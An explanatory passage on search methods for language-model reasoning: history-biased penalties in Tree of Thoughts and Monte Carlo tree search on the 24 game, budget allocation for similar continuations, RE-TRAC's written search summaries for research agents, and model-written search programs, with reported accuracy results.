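
*Tree of Thoughts* doesn't check whether two of its five surviving states are the same. For the numbers 1, 11, 11 and 13, Cheng (2026), in *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search*, shows a first round in which 11 − 1 = 10 takes up two of the five places. Cheng's method, BASIN, sorts states into groups that pursue the same line of reasoning and lowers a state's score according to how often the search has already chosen its group:

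new score = original score − λ × log(1 + earlier visits).

With λ (lambda) set to 3, as in most of the experiments, one earlier visit lowers the score by about 2.1 points and three lower it by about 4.2. In the example, the penalty removes the duplicate and makes room for 1 + 11 = 12, which leads to (13 − 11) × 12 = 24. The search can still return to a group it has already visited if the score is high enough.

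For the 24 game, two states belong to the same group if they have the same numbers left and the search reached them by the same kinds of operation in the same order. So 13 − 12 + 2 and 13 + 2 − 12 belong to different groups even though both equal 3, because the subtraction and addition come in a different order.

When Cheng added the penalty to *Tree of Thoughts*, accuracy on 100 puzzles rose from 66% to 72% for GPT-4o-mini and from 43% to 65% for Qwen3-27B. GPT-4o-mini gained mostly on puzzles where the original search had concentrated on a few groups. On the puzzles where the original search had spread out most, accuracy fell by ten points. Cheng therefore tried a second version that weakens the penalty for groups whose states have looked promising.

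| Model and search method | No penalty | Plain penalty | Weaker for promising groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts | 67% | 61% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Monte Carlo tree search | 46% | 42% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Monte Carlo tree search | 24% | 27% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Monte Carlo tree search | 49% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Monte Carlo tree search | 61% | 65% | 72% |

The plain penalty hurt three of these five searches. Monte Carlo tree search already favours moves with few visits, so pushing it further that way can lead it away from a good line. The second version helped all five, but it needs a reliable way to judge what is promising. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries, replacing a model's assessment of quality with the search's own score cut accuracy from 59% to 34%.

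Less repetition doesn't fully explain the results. With GPT-4, *Tree of Thoughts* explored about 28 groups per puzzle in all three versions, but accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. Which groups the search explored must have mattered more than how many, though with only 100 puzzles, some of the difference may be chance.

Repetition can also come from the model's suggestions. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, sampled many continuations from the same point in GSM8K solutions. An automatic measure of similarity rated most pairs as nearly identical in meaning. They then made the search request fewer continuations where the continuations were similar. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, this cut Monte Carlo tree search from about 134,000 tokens to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Relying on this measure would be riskier in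 the 24 game, where 13 + 12 and 13 − 12 look alike but only one can lead to a solution.

### A written record for research tasks

A program can't hold an exact tree for a task like web research, because nobody can list the permitted moves. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model keep a record of the search in prose instead. The paper first examines failed runs of three research agents on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts online. In 83% to 93% of these runs, the agent had planned to explore some branch and never did. Successful runs may also leave such branches unexplored, so the figure doesn't show that the omissions caused the failures.

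In RE-TRAC, the model ends each attempt by writing a summary of its conclusions, the evidence it has checked, and the branches that have failed or are still open. The next attempt starts from this summary, for up to eight rounds. Large models scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher this way than with the ordinary method. Zhu and colleagues also trained small models to use the summaries. One with 30 billion parameters reached 53%, compared with 43% for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an agent of the same size.

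Part of the gain could come from making several attempts. But the agents used fewer tokens and fewer searches in each successive round, which suggests they were repeating less. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, summarizing a failed branch helped no more than deleting it. RE-TRAC's summaries also list what remains to be tried, which may be the more useful part.

### Letting the model write the search program

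For a problem with clear rules, a model can write and run a search program, such as the plain depth-first search that solved all of Lin and colleagues' puzzles. The model then only has to state the problem correctly. *Tree of Thoughts* mentions an earlier system, LLM+P, that similarly leaves the planning to a classical planner.

Stating the problem correctly in code can be hard. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a program that allows only whole numbers will miss this solution. One that uses ordinary decimal arithmetic gets 23.99999999999999 because of rounding, and rejects the solution if it tests for exactly 24. Both programs would examine every branch in their search and wrongly report that the puzzle is impossible. Exact fractions avoid both errors, but the model has to choose to use them.

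Such mistakes are easier to find than mistakes in a chain of thought. An auditor can run the program on puzzles with known answers, read the rule that generates its moves, and have it log every state. The log is also an accurate record of the search, which a model's own account may not be. But a model's success with a program is weak evidence of how it searches in its own text, so a study of wandering would have to forbid code or separately score answers that used code.

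The approach also depends on a program being able to list the moves and test for the goal. In mathematics, a program can check a finished formal proof but can't list every idea that might lead to one, so the model still has to decide what to try next.
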